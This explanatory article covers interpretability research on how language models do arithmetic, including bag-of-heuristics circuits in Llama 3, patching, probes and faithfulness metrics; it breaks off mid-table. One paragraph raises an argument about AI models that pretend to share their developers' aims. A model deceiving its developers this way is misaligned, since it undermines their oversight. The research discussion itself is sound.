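# Bag-of-heuristics accounts of arithmetic and reasoning in language models

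## What it means to answer by heuristics, and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its predictions fit a very large body of writing, and nobody programs in a rule for subtraction. Many models nonetheless complete "226 − 68 =" with "158". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a model, try to find out how. According to one account that has gained ground since 2024, the model adds up the effects of many narrow rules, each right about only part of the answer, instead of using a single method for subtraction. Researchers call such a collection of rules a bag of heuristics.

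### Three ways to answer 226 − 68

A model could answer 226 − 68 by recall if "226 − 68 = 158" appeared in its training text and its weights stored the answer much as they store the capital of France. Recall takes little computation but a lot of storage. There are about half a million subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000 with non-negative results, and storing the answer to one doesn't help with the others.

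It could instead carry out a general procedure, such as the column subtraction that children learn. Six is less than eight, so the procedure borrows ten from the tens column, and sixteen minus eight is eight. The tens column now holds one, which is less than six, so the procedure borrows again, and eleven minus six is five. One hundred remains. The same few steps work for numbers of any length, and they must be done in order because the tens digit depends on whether the units column borrowed.

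The remaining possibility is a set of heuristics. A heuristic here is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern in the input and raises the score of every answer that fits it. An even number minus an even number is even, so one rule raises all even answers. A number ending in 6 minus a number ending in 8 ends in 8, so another raises 148, 158, 168 and so on. Rules about rough size raise whole ranges. With invented weights, the scores might come out like this:

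| Candidate | Even (+1) | Ends in 8 (+2) | 150 to 180 (+2) | 140 to 160 (+1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 157 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 158 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 168 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

No single rule contains the answer, and the rules can run in any order or all at once, yet together they select 158. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) use this subtraction as their running example and conclude that Meta's Llama 3 models work roughly this way. They place the mechanism between memorisation and an algorithm, because training fixes each rule in the weights, but the rules combine to produce answers that no single rule stores.

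The line between a set of heuristics and a procedure can be blurry. A model that has a rule for every pair of digits, plus rules that pass a borrow from each column to the next, is doing column subtraction. In practice, a procedure differs from a set of heuristics in that its parts depend on one another in sequence and the whole keeps working on numbers unlike those in training.

### What happens in one forward pass

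Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it takes as input. Llama 3 8B treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it reads "226 − 68 =" as four tokens rather than digit by digit. This makes column subtraction harder to set up, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read digits one by one might work differently.

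Each token becomes a long list of numbers, a vector. One run of the network from these vectors to a prediction of the next token is a forward pass. As the pass goes up through the layers, every token position keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as a plain sum. Simplified a little, it is:

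stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Unroll this over all the layers and the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything that any component has added on the way.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the "=" can copy information from the positions of 226, the minus sign and 68, but never from a position further right. The feed-forward part of each layer, called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons has two sets of weights. The first defines a pattern, and the neuron fires more strongly the better the incoming vector matches it. The second is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its firing. A neuron that fires when both operands are even and adds a vector favouring even answers would be a heuristic in the sense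 above. Many real neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, as Barez and colleagues explain, so some researchers work instead with "features", which are usually directions in the vector space that each stand for one concept.

At the end of the pass, the model converts the final vector at "=" into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is the token's score before conversion to a probability. Because the stream is a sum, each component's direct contribution to a logit is also a term in a sum, up to a rescaling step. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to measure effects in logits for this reason. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on what the other components have contributed. The description of rules as casting votes is therefore fairly literal,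 since their contributions add up in the logits before the final conversion turns them into a choice.

### Serial steps, parallel steps and the limit of depth

One way to add eight numbers is to keep a running total, which takes seven additions, one after another. Another is to add them in four pairs, add the four results in two pairs, and then add the last two. This also takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the additions within a round do not depend on one another. The first method is serial, and the second is parallel because some of its steps can run at the same time. Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. The standard example is squaring a number repeatedly and keeping the remainder after some division each time, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

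Within a transformer layer, all the attention heads run in parallel, and so do all the neurons in the MLP. But each layer can only build on what earlier layers have produced, so the number of layers, the model's depth, limits how many steps can depend on one another within a forward pass. A model with 32 layers has 32 such stages, whatever the question. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count more finely, in elementary operations on at most two numbers. For one forward pass of Google's Gemma 3 models at the longest permitted input, their upper bounds range from 4,490 sequential operations for the smallest model they analysed to 11,662 for the largest. The number of useful reasoning steps is presumably far lower, because these are upper bounds and include each round of addition needed to sum a long list inside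 a layer.

A model can get around the cap by writing out its reasoning. Each intermediate step it writes joins the input, so the next forward pass starts again from the bottom layer with that step's result available. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), writing T tokens sends the information through T forward passes in sequence. A model that writes "units: 8, borrow one" before working on the tens can read the borrow from the text instead of computing it in the same pass as the tens digit.

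Theory supports this, within limits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without written steps, transformers of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of highly parallel problems. With T written steps, they can solve anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring and similar tasks, most of all in shallow models. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, whereas a polynomial number lets transformers solve every problem solvable in polynomial time.

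Results of this sort describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and they can be of very little use for predicting how a model of ordinary size behaves. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) is motivated by a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which shows that a model with L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence if H × d × p is at most n to the power 2^(−4L). Here H is the number of attention heads per layer, d their dimension, p the bits of precision, and n the size of the problem. For a two-layer model, the right-hand side is the 256th root of n. Even with 8 heads of dimension 64 at 16 bits, n would have to be a number with about a thousand digits before the theorem applied. The theorem proves that the limit exists, but not at what problem size it affects models in practice.

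Limited depth also doesn't force a model to use heuristics on 226 − 68. Column subtraction on three digits takes three dependent steps, and Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. Longer sums can be done in fewer steps by working in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on the known result that circuits can add and multiply in a depth that grows only logarithmically with the number of digits. So if a model answers small subtractions with a bag of heuristics, a shortage of layers is a poor explanation, and we have to look at which mechanisms training produces easily.

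### What errors can show

Behavioural evidence about a model's method is the easiest to collect. Researchers give the model many problems and study the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model that relies on recall should be more accurate on sums that appeared more often in its training text, while one that runs a general procedure should do about as well on unfamiliar numbers as on familiar ones.

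Single errors are harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers 168. Column subtraction gives that result if the borrow from the units never reaches the tens, but the bag of heuristics in the table can give it too, because 158 and 168 tie if the rule for 140 to 160 fails to fire. Two models can even agree on every test question while computing their answers quite differently, and Barez and colleagues base much of their case for looking inside models on this possibility. Mechanistic evidence concerns what a model's components do, and it comes from a handful of techniques, each of which misses different things.

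### Changing the inside: patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on another prompt and records how the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with three forward passes. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the internal activity. In the second, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the one saved from the first pass. If the output moves towards "Paris", the saved vector carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

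The choice of prompts determines what a patch can detect. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, between arithmetic questions with different operands. At the last position, attention in layers 11 to 18 had a large effect, and so did the MLPs around layer 20. When they chose pairs of questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, the effect of those MLPs fell sharply, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. So the attention layers were carrying the operands, and the MLPs were contributing information about the result. The experiment locates the computation but does not show what rule the MLPs apply.

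The direction of copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that copying activity from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activity into an intact run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components is sufficient alone, neither is necessary, so a researcher who only corrupts components one at a time will see no change and miss both.

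Ablation is a cruder method that sets a component to zero, or to its average over many prompts, to see what the model loses. The average is usually the better choice because it keeps whatever is common to all the prompts (that the answer is a number, say) and deletes only what varies. Removing the "even" rule from the table still leaves 158 ahead, 5 to 4. A test that scored only right and wrong answers would make the rule look irrelevant, even though it contributed to the correct logit. A further complication in real networks is that other components sometimes compensate for the ablated one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which this compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

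### Circuits and faithfulness

When patching has picked out the components that matter for a task, researchers call that subset a circuit and ask how much of the behaviour it accounts for. They leave the circuit running, set everything else to its average, and compute

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

The score might be the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit. If the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit alone 0.84, then faithfulness is (0.84 − 0.2) ÷ (1.0 − 0.2), or 0.8. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also tests completeness by ablating only the circuit. If the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, the score should then fall to about that of the fully ablated model.

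A high score is good evidence that the circuit can do the task, but weaker evidence than it seems for any further claim. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor choices, such as whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, can change the same circuit's score considerably. A task can also have more than one faithful circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, for alternative circuits on a task that asks which of two people received something. They found two that each solve the task perfectly but share only 96 connections, out of 1,158 in one and 1,289 in the other. Two research groups could therefore explain how a model does the same additions in different terms, and both have sound evidence.

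The findings also depend on the size of the parts researchers examine. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, from five models. Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs varied little between examples, but by one of their two methods, removing another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as removing its own. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task, but the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of any one example's circuit. For addition, this low reuse is roughly what a bag of heuristics would produce, because different sums would trigger different rules. But the other tasks showed low reuse too, and neurons that respond to several unrelated things could also produce it.

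### Reading the inside: probes

A linear probe reads a model's activations without changing them. To find out whether the last digit of the answer is present at the "=" after layer 16, a researcher collects the residual stream vectors there for thousands of subtractions and trains a linear classifier to predict the digit from them. If the classifier does well on new problems, the vectors contain the digit in an easily readable form. Repeating this at each layer shows roughly where the digit appears.

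Finding that information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. The method's limits have been known at least since *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed them. A powerful enough probe may compute the digit itself from the operands, so careful studies keep the probe simple and compare it with one trained on random labels. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form the probe cannot detect.

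Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the information a probe can find in a model with the information the model uses. They ranked the internal features of Google's Gemma 2 9B by how heavily a truthfulness probe weighted them, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by about 12 per cent. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, against 1 per cent for random features. In arithmetic, an intermediate result that a probe finds, such as a borrow, may therefore be a step in the computation, but researchers still have to intervene on it to show that later layers depend on it.

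### The question behind the cases

These tools can show how a particular model gets to 158. The larger question is why training produced that method, and whether training favours computations that finish in few serial steps over others that would predict the text equally well. This matters for arguments about deceptive AI. According to one such argument, a model that only pretended to share its developers' aims would need extra steps of reasoning to keep up the pretence, so a training process that favoured quick computation would tend to select against it.

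## Multiplication and logic puzzles solved by matching pieces of familiar solutions

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models of the time on multiplication, logic puzzles and a small optimisation problem. The models did well on easy cases but failed on larger ones that the same rules would have solved. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models relied on subgraph matching, which means reproducing and joining fragments of worked solutions from training, and had not learned the rules. These fragments are used in sequence, whereas the heuristics in a bag of heuristics act at the same time and their effects are added together. In both accounts, the model depends on narrow patterns and should fail on problems that contain few familiar ones.

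Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' internal activity, so all their evidence is behavioural.

### A multiplication drawn as a graph

To look for fragments of solutions, they needed a standard way of cutting a solution up. They used computation graphs, in which every value that an algorithm produces is a node, with arrows leading to it from the values that went into it. Their example is 7 × 49 by the school method:

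| Stage | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | the digits in the question |
| 1 | 63, 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 6, 8 and 2 | the units digit and the carry of each product |
| 3 | 14 | 6 + 8, the tens column |
| 4 | 4 and 1 | the units digit and the carry of 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 + 1, the hundreds column |
| 6 | 343 | the digits 3, 4 and 3 joined together |

The longest chain of arrows has six steps, so the graph's reasoning depth is 6. This depth describes the written method, not the number of layers in a network. Reasoning width is meant to show how many values a solver must track at once. It is based on each value's shortest distance from the question, and the most common distance here is two steps, which four values share. Average parallelism is the number of values divided by the reasoning depth, or 14 ÷ 6, about 2.3. GPT-4's accuracy at multiplication fell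 as average parallelism rose.

The graph describes one algorithm for the problem. As the previous section mentioned, multiplication can also be done with much shallower algorithms, which have different graphs, so a model that answers 343 need not have gone through these six stages.

### Digits that a model can get without doing the sum

Some digits of a product are much easier to predict than others. The answer to 7 × 49 must end in 3 because 7 × 9 does, whatever stands in front of the 9. Dziri and colleagues put a number on this with relative information gain:

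relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y given X)) ÷ H(Y)

Here Y is a digit of the answer, X is some part of the question, and H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a value is. The result is 0 if knowing X does not reduce the uncertainty about Y, and 1 if X determines Y.

For two five-digit numbers, the two last digits together score 1 for the last digit of the product, while either alone scores 0.22. The two first digits score 0.79 for the first digit of the product. The two last digits score only 0.10 for the tens digit, and Dziri and colleagues report nothing above 0.01 for the middle digits. A model that picks up simple correlations should therefore get the first and last digits of the answer right and the middle digits wrong.

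GPT-4 got almost no products of two five-digit numbers entirely right, but it got the first digit and the last digit right almost every time, the first two digits in 98 per cent of cases and the last two in 63 per cent. Finding the last digit takes only a rule like the one the previous section described for 226 − 68. The first digit can't be found from the leading digits of the two factors alone, since the product of two numbers that start with 1 can start with 1, 2 or 3, so GPT-4 was presumably also using something like a rough estimate of size.

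### Inside and outside the training range

The logic puzzles were versions of Einstein's puzzle. Several people live in a row of houses, each with a different name, favourite sport and car, and the solver fills in a grid using clues such as "Arnold is in the third house". Each node of the graph is a partly filled grid, and each step fills whichever cells need the fewest clues.

In the optimisation problem, the solver gets a list of whole numbers between −5 and 5 and has to choose those with the highest total without choosing two neighbours. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 the best choice is 3 and 5. The standard method, dynamic programming, starts at the right-hand end and works out the best total available from each position onwards:

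best from here = the largest of (best from the next position), (this number + best from two positions on) and 0

The totals for this list, from right to left, are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. Each total depends on the ones before it, so they must be computed in order.

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT got 55 per cent. With a few solved examples, GPT-4 scored 56 per cent on three-digit by three-digit problems, 3 per cent on four-digit by four-digit problems and 0 per cent on five-digit by five-digit problems. ChatGPT solved 80 per cent of logic puzzles with two houses and two attributes, but none with four houses and four attributes.

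To test whether the models just needed more training on these tasks, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 number lists and 41,000 puzzles. GPT-3 was then close to perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. They also trained it on worked solutions, so that it wrote out every step before answering, and the result was the same. Training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off cost $50,000 for the version without steps and $40,000 for the version with them, but did not improve accuracy on the larger multiplications.

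The failure with written steps is more surprising, because each step is simple and GPT-3 was trained on it many times. But larger multiplications also require more steps and more digits to keep aligned, so a model could be able to do each step and still make mistakes in keeping track of the whole calculation.

### Evidence for matching

Dziri and colleagues tested this more directly by searching the training data for fragments, each made up of a step that fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote and everything that step depended on. In the graph above, the fragment for 14 consists of 14 itself, 6 and 8, 63 and 28, and the three digits of the question. In both multiplication and dynamic programming, fragments from problems that GPT-3 got right appeared significantly more often in training than fragments from problems it got wrong.

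The matching account predicts this, but so do other accounts. A model that followed the school method but had learned common steps better than rare ones would also do best on problems made of common steps. Nobody changed how often a fragment appeared in training to see whether accuracy changed too, which would have been a stronger test.

Correct answers that come after wrong working are harder to explain by a learned procedure. When fine-tuned GPT-3 multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size not included in its fine-tuning on written steps, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers came after working with at least one error. So the answer often did not follow from the steps. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had seen such products in its original training text. There are 810,000 products of that size, so recall seems unlikely to explain many of the correct answers. Rules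 that act directly on the two numbers could have produced the same result.

They also classified the errors. A local error is a wrong step from correct inputs, such as writing 7 × 9 = 73. A propagation error is a correct step from a wrong input, such as then carrying the 7 from 73. A restoration error is a correct value that does not follow from the step before, such as writing down 4 after adding 6 and 8 to get 15.

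Nearly every value in the early stages of the graph was fully correct, but the share fell steeply towards zero in later stages. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors, and restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the dynamic programming problem. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models could do single steps but could not combine them. The restoration errors support this better than the propagation errors do, because a single mistake affects every value that depends on it. Propagation errors would therefore be the majority in almost any long calculation with occasional mistakes.

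### Why errors should compound, and when they need not

Suppose a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error makes the answer wrong. It will complete 100 steps correctly with probability 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 per cent, and 1,000 steps almost never. Dziri and colleagues prove two results of this kind, one for many separate applications of a step and one for a chain in which each step uses the previous result.

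The proof for chains is short. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong when its input is right, and let c be the greatest chance that a step produces the right value from a wrong input. If s(n) is the probability of being right after n steps, then

s(n) ≤ (1 − ε) × s(n − 1) + c × (1 − s(n − 1))

The first term covers chains that were right and stayed right, and the second covers those that were wrong and recovered. As n grows, the upper bound on s(n) approaches c ÷ (c + ε). With ε at 1 per cent and c at 0.1 per cent, this limit is about 9 per cent.

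The argument assumes that ε stays the same as problems get longer and that c is small, because a wrong value becomes right only by luck. The second assumption fails for a model that checks its work and corrects mistakes. If corrections raise c to 9 per cent, the same formula allows 90 per cent accuracy on chains of any length. Dziri and colleagues point out that the proofs also apply to any solver that makes occasional errors. The proofs are therefore not evidence that a model matches fragments rather than following the correct method with occasional slips.

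Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. A model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step, and about 690 at 99.9 per cent. They also tested the assumption of a constant error rate by having models keep a running total of values from a list they were given, with instructions about which value to add next. Without written reasoning, the models became less accurate as the task went on, and they did worse still when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier answers. Their errors were therefore not independent, and the simple formula overestimated how many steps they would complete. Models trained to reason in writing before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes. One of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single response.

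The independence assumption holds rather better in long addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give just the answer. One common error was carrying wrongly, or failing to carry, at columns that add up to 9 or 10. On problems with exactly 15 such columns, the position of the first carrying error was often close to what a fixed, independent risk at each column would produce. But a uniform risk per step doesn't explain two other patterns. Most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from adding the numbers with one of them shifted sideways, and GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because it reads digits in groups of three.

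Checking doesn't abolish compounding altogether. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that checks each step, keeps the first attempt that passes, and gives up after R failed attempts. If the check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and at most a fraction α of the attempts it accepts are wrong, then the chance of getting all N steps right is at least

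((1 − ρ^R) × (1 − α))^N

The number of steps is still an exponent, but extra attempts can bring the first factor arbitrarily close to 1. The quality of the check then limits the success rate. In a hypothetical example, the check rejects half of all attempts and wrongly accepts 0.02 per cent. A 100-step task with up to 12 attempts per step succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

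### How reasoning models multiply

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to write out long working, including checks and fresh starts, before answering. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that OpenAI's first such model, o1, struggled with numbers of more than nine digits, while the earlier GPT-4o struggled with four. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that o1 scored 30 out of 30 on products of two five-digit numbers, where GPT-4 had scored zero two years before. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 4 out of 30, against 28 for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, which is out of line with R1's record on other benchmarks.

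GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 made no mistakes in the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test of seven multiplications, up to nine digits by nine, with five attempts at each. The May 2025 version reported that no model could solve the largest problem, but its answer key for that problem contained a rounding error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The largest problem is 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and that pair of numbers may well have appeared in the models' training data.

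The written working doesn't always follow the school method. A companion page, *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, reproduces an attempt at 1,234,567 × 8,901,234 by the reasoning model o3-mini. The model splits the second number into 8,900,000 and 1,234. To multiply the first number by 89, it multiplies by 90 and subtracts the number once. This approach suits these particular digits, and the computation graph of long multiplication would describe it poorly.

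Reasoning models still do better on familiar material. Liu and colleagues gave eight open-weight reasoning models 32 attempts at each of many arithmetic problems. All eight solved every base-10 addition problem, up to ten digits, at least once. In base-7 multiplication, which follows the same rules but rarely appears in print, they failed to solve 40 per cent of the problems on average. This looks like the effect of training frequency that Dziri and colleagues described, although a model that converts to base 10 and back also has more steps where it can make a mistake.

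In 2025, accuracy similarly fell as logic puzzles got longer. *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 85 per cent on the shallowest problems in a set of deduction problems and 7 per cent on the deepest. DeepSeek-R1 is now well behind the best models, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

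### Learning to multiply without writing the steps

Written steps can also help if they are present only during training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, to multiply two four-digit numbers. They wrote all numbers units first, so that carries run in the direction the model writes. The training set had 80,800 of the 81 million possible problems, far too few for a model to succeed by memorizing answers.

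One network trained on questions and answers alone. A second network's training data also included partial products and running sums, written between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of these steps, until none were left. The second network then got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps. The first got under 1 per cent right, although about 81 per cent of its individual digits were correct. A network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better when trained on questions and answers alone.

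The digits that ordinary training failed to teach were the ones in the middle. Counting from the units, the network learned the first, second and eighth digits almost at once and the third later, but never the fourth to the seventh. This fits the pattern that relative information gain predicts. In long multiplication, the total for each column is

column total = sum of the digit products that belong in the column + carry from the column before

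The last digit of this total goes into the answer and the rest is the next carry. The fourth column uses four products of digits directly and depends on six more through the carry, so knowing only a few input digits gives little information about the result.

The first layer of the successful network combined pairs of digits and stored the resulting products at various positions in the text, and the second layer collected the products it needed for the next digit of the answer. Using a linear probe, Bai and colleagues could read the column totals far more accurately from the successful network's activations than from the failed network's. When they changed single digits in the question, the scores for the middle digits of the answer responded correctly only in the successful network.

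Their best evidence comes from a third way of training, in which they gave a network no written steps but added a second objective, to make the column totals readable from its second-layer attention heads. This network reached 99 per cent accuracy. Two layers are therefore enough for the task, and the first network failed because ordinary training did not find a solution that the architecture allows.

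The experiment tested only four-digit by four-digit multiplication, so it doesn't show whether the successful networks could have handled longer numbers, where GPT-3 failed. Ordinary training also works better in larger models, and Bai and colleagues cite one with two billion parameters that reached 95 per cent accuracy. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the premise that multiplication needs distant digits to interact, and attributes the apparent need to writing numbers in a single line. When the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication.

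Some large models can now do the same multiplications without a special layout or written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) showed 13 models ten solved examples and had them answer four-digit by four-digit problems immediately. Qwen3.5 got 99.3 per cent right, GPT-5.5 got 98.5 per cent and GPT-5.2 got 33.2 per cent. The comparison is rough because the researchers used commercial services whose settings they could not control. An eight-digit answer usually takes several tokens, and so several forward passes, but the first pass must already produce the leading digits. The most accurate models may combine partial products as Bai and colleagues' network did, or they may have a larger and better set of narrow rules.

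## How Llama 3 answers 226 − 68

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model combines partial results or relies on many narrow rules. To find out which, Nikankin and colleagues (presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) looked inside four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, and the older open models Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They chose arithmetic with two small whole numbers, which is simple enough that researchers can run every problem and record what each neuron does.

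### The problems

Each prompt has the same four-token form as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. The answer must also be a single token, which allows answers up to 1,000 in Llama 3 and up to 520 in the other two models. A model therefore has to produce all of "158" in one forward pass rather than digit by digit. Division answers are rounded down, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Stolfo and colleagues had put two solved examples before each question, but Nikankin and colleagues used none, to avoid picking up components that have no direct part in the calculation.

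They used 100 problems per operator to find the important components and another 100 to test them, keeping only problems that the model answered correctly. This excluded few problems for Llama 3 8B, which got 97 per cent of additions right, 96 per cent of subtractions, 92 per cent of divisions and 84 per cent of multiplications. But Pythia got only 4 per cent of subtractions right, and GPT-J 9 per cent. The few problems left for these two models may be unusual, such as subtractions common enough to recall, so the results from these models are weaker support for a general account.

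### How the two numbers meet

To find the components that matter, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. One component at a time, they replaced activity on "226 − 68 =" with activity on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and measured how far the model moved from 158 towards 38. Their measure comes from Stolfo and colleagues. If P is a probability before the replacement and P* the probability after it, then

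effect = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) ÷ P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) ÷ P*(158)]

Suppose the replacement lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.004. The part for 158 is 0.5 and the part for 38 is 3, so the effect is their average, 1.75. Most of the effect comes from 38, even though that answer is still very unlikely. This is a weakness of measuring relative changes, but Nikankin and colleagues repeated the measurement with logits and found that the same components were the most important.

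The circuit needs only six of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 attention heads for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. It uses three of these heads for all four operators. Counting layers from zero, one in layer 2 copies the operator to the "=" position, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. Stopping earlier tokens from passing information to the positions these heads read did not hurt the circuit's performance. So what the heads copy about 68 depends only on the token 68, and the model first combines the two numbers at the "=".

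By then the model has added some information about each number. The MLP in the first layer has one neuron that fires for numbers above 100, another for numbers ending in 8, and another for numbers near 17 or 170. Neurons in later layers can use these features without working them out from the token.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found the same layout in three-digit addition. Replacing the vector at the last position with one from another problem had no effect in the early layers, but from layer 17 onwards it always made the model give the other problem's answer. When Yan removed attention from layer 17 and all later layers, accuracy fell to almost zero, but it stayed above 99.9 per cent when the removal started at layer 18. Yan counts layers from one, so layer 17 is the one with the head that copies the first number. After the attention step in that layer, 16 MLPs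 do the remaining computation in sequence, all acting on a single vector.

A linear probe can read the answer from that vector, and only from that position, starting at layer 16. The answer emerges gradually. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained similar probes on Llama 3 8B and found that accuracy passed 50 per cent at layer 19 and peaked at 92 per cent at layer 29.

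The circuit had a mean faithfulness of 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Faithfulness is based on a score, the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, which is a generous standard. If a circuit gave 168 a logit of 20 and 158 a logit of 19, it would score 0.95. If the fully ablated model scored 0.2, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.94, even though its answer would be wrong. A mean of 0.96 therefore does not mean that the circuit alone gets 96 per cent of problems right.

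### Narrowing the circuit to 200 neurons per layer

Each MLP in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues patched them one at a time in the middle and late layers and found that only a few had much effect. Keeping the top 200 in each layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, was enough for high faithfulness, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operator over 16 layers. On average, the sets for two operators shared 54 per cent of their combined neurons, so the researchers treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four separate circuits.

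An even smaller set of neurons is indispensable for addition. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) set the 320 neurons with the largest effects in Llama 3 8B to zero, and accuracy fell from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent. Setting 320 random neurons to zero left accuracy at 92.1 per cent.

### The types of rule

Nikankin and colleagues worked out what a neuron does from its input and output. They plotted its activity for every pair of numbers to see which problems it responds to. To see which answers it promotes, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream.

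Some neurons promote the answers to the problems that activate them. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24, for example, fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, including 226 − 68, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons direct heuristics. Other neurons, which they call indirect heuristics, respond to just one of the two numbers in the problem and seem to supply information for later layers to use. One in layer 16 fires when the second number in a subtraction ends in 8, as 68 does, but the numbers whose logits it raises most are 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection with that digit.

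By looking through many such plots, the researchers arrived at five types of rule:

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example | Numbers it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | addition, results from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
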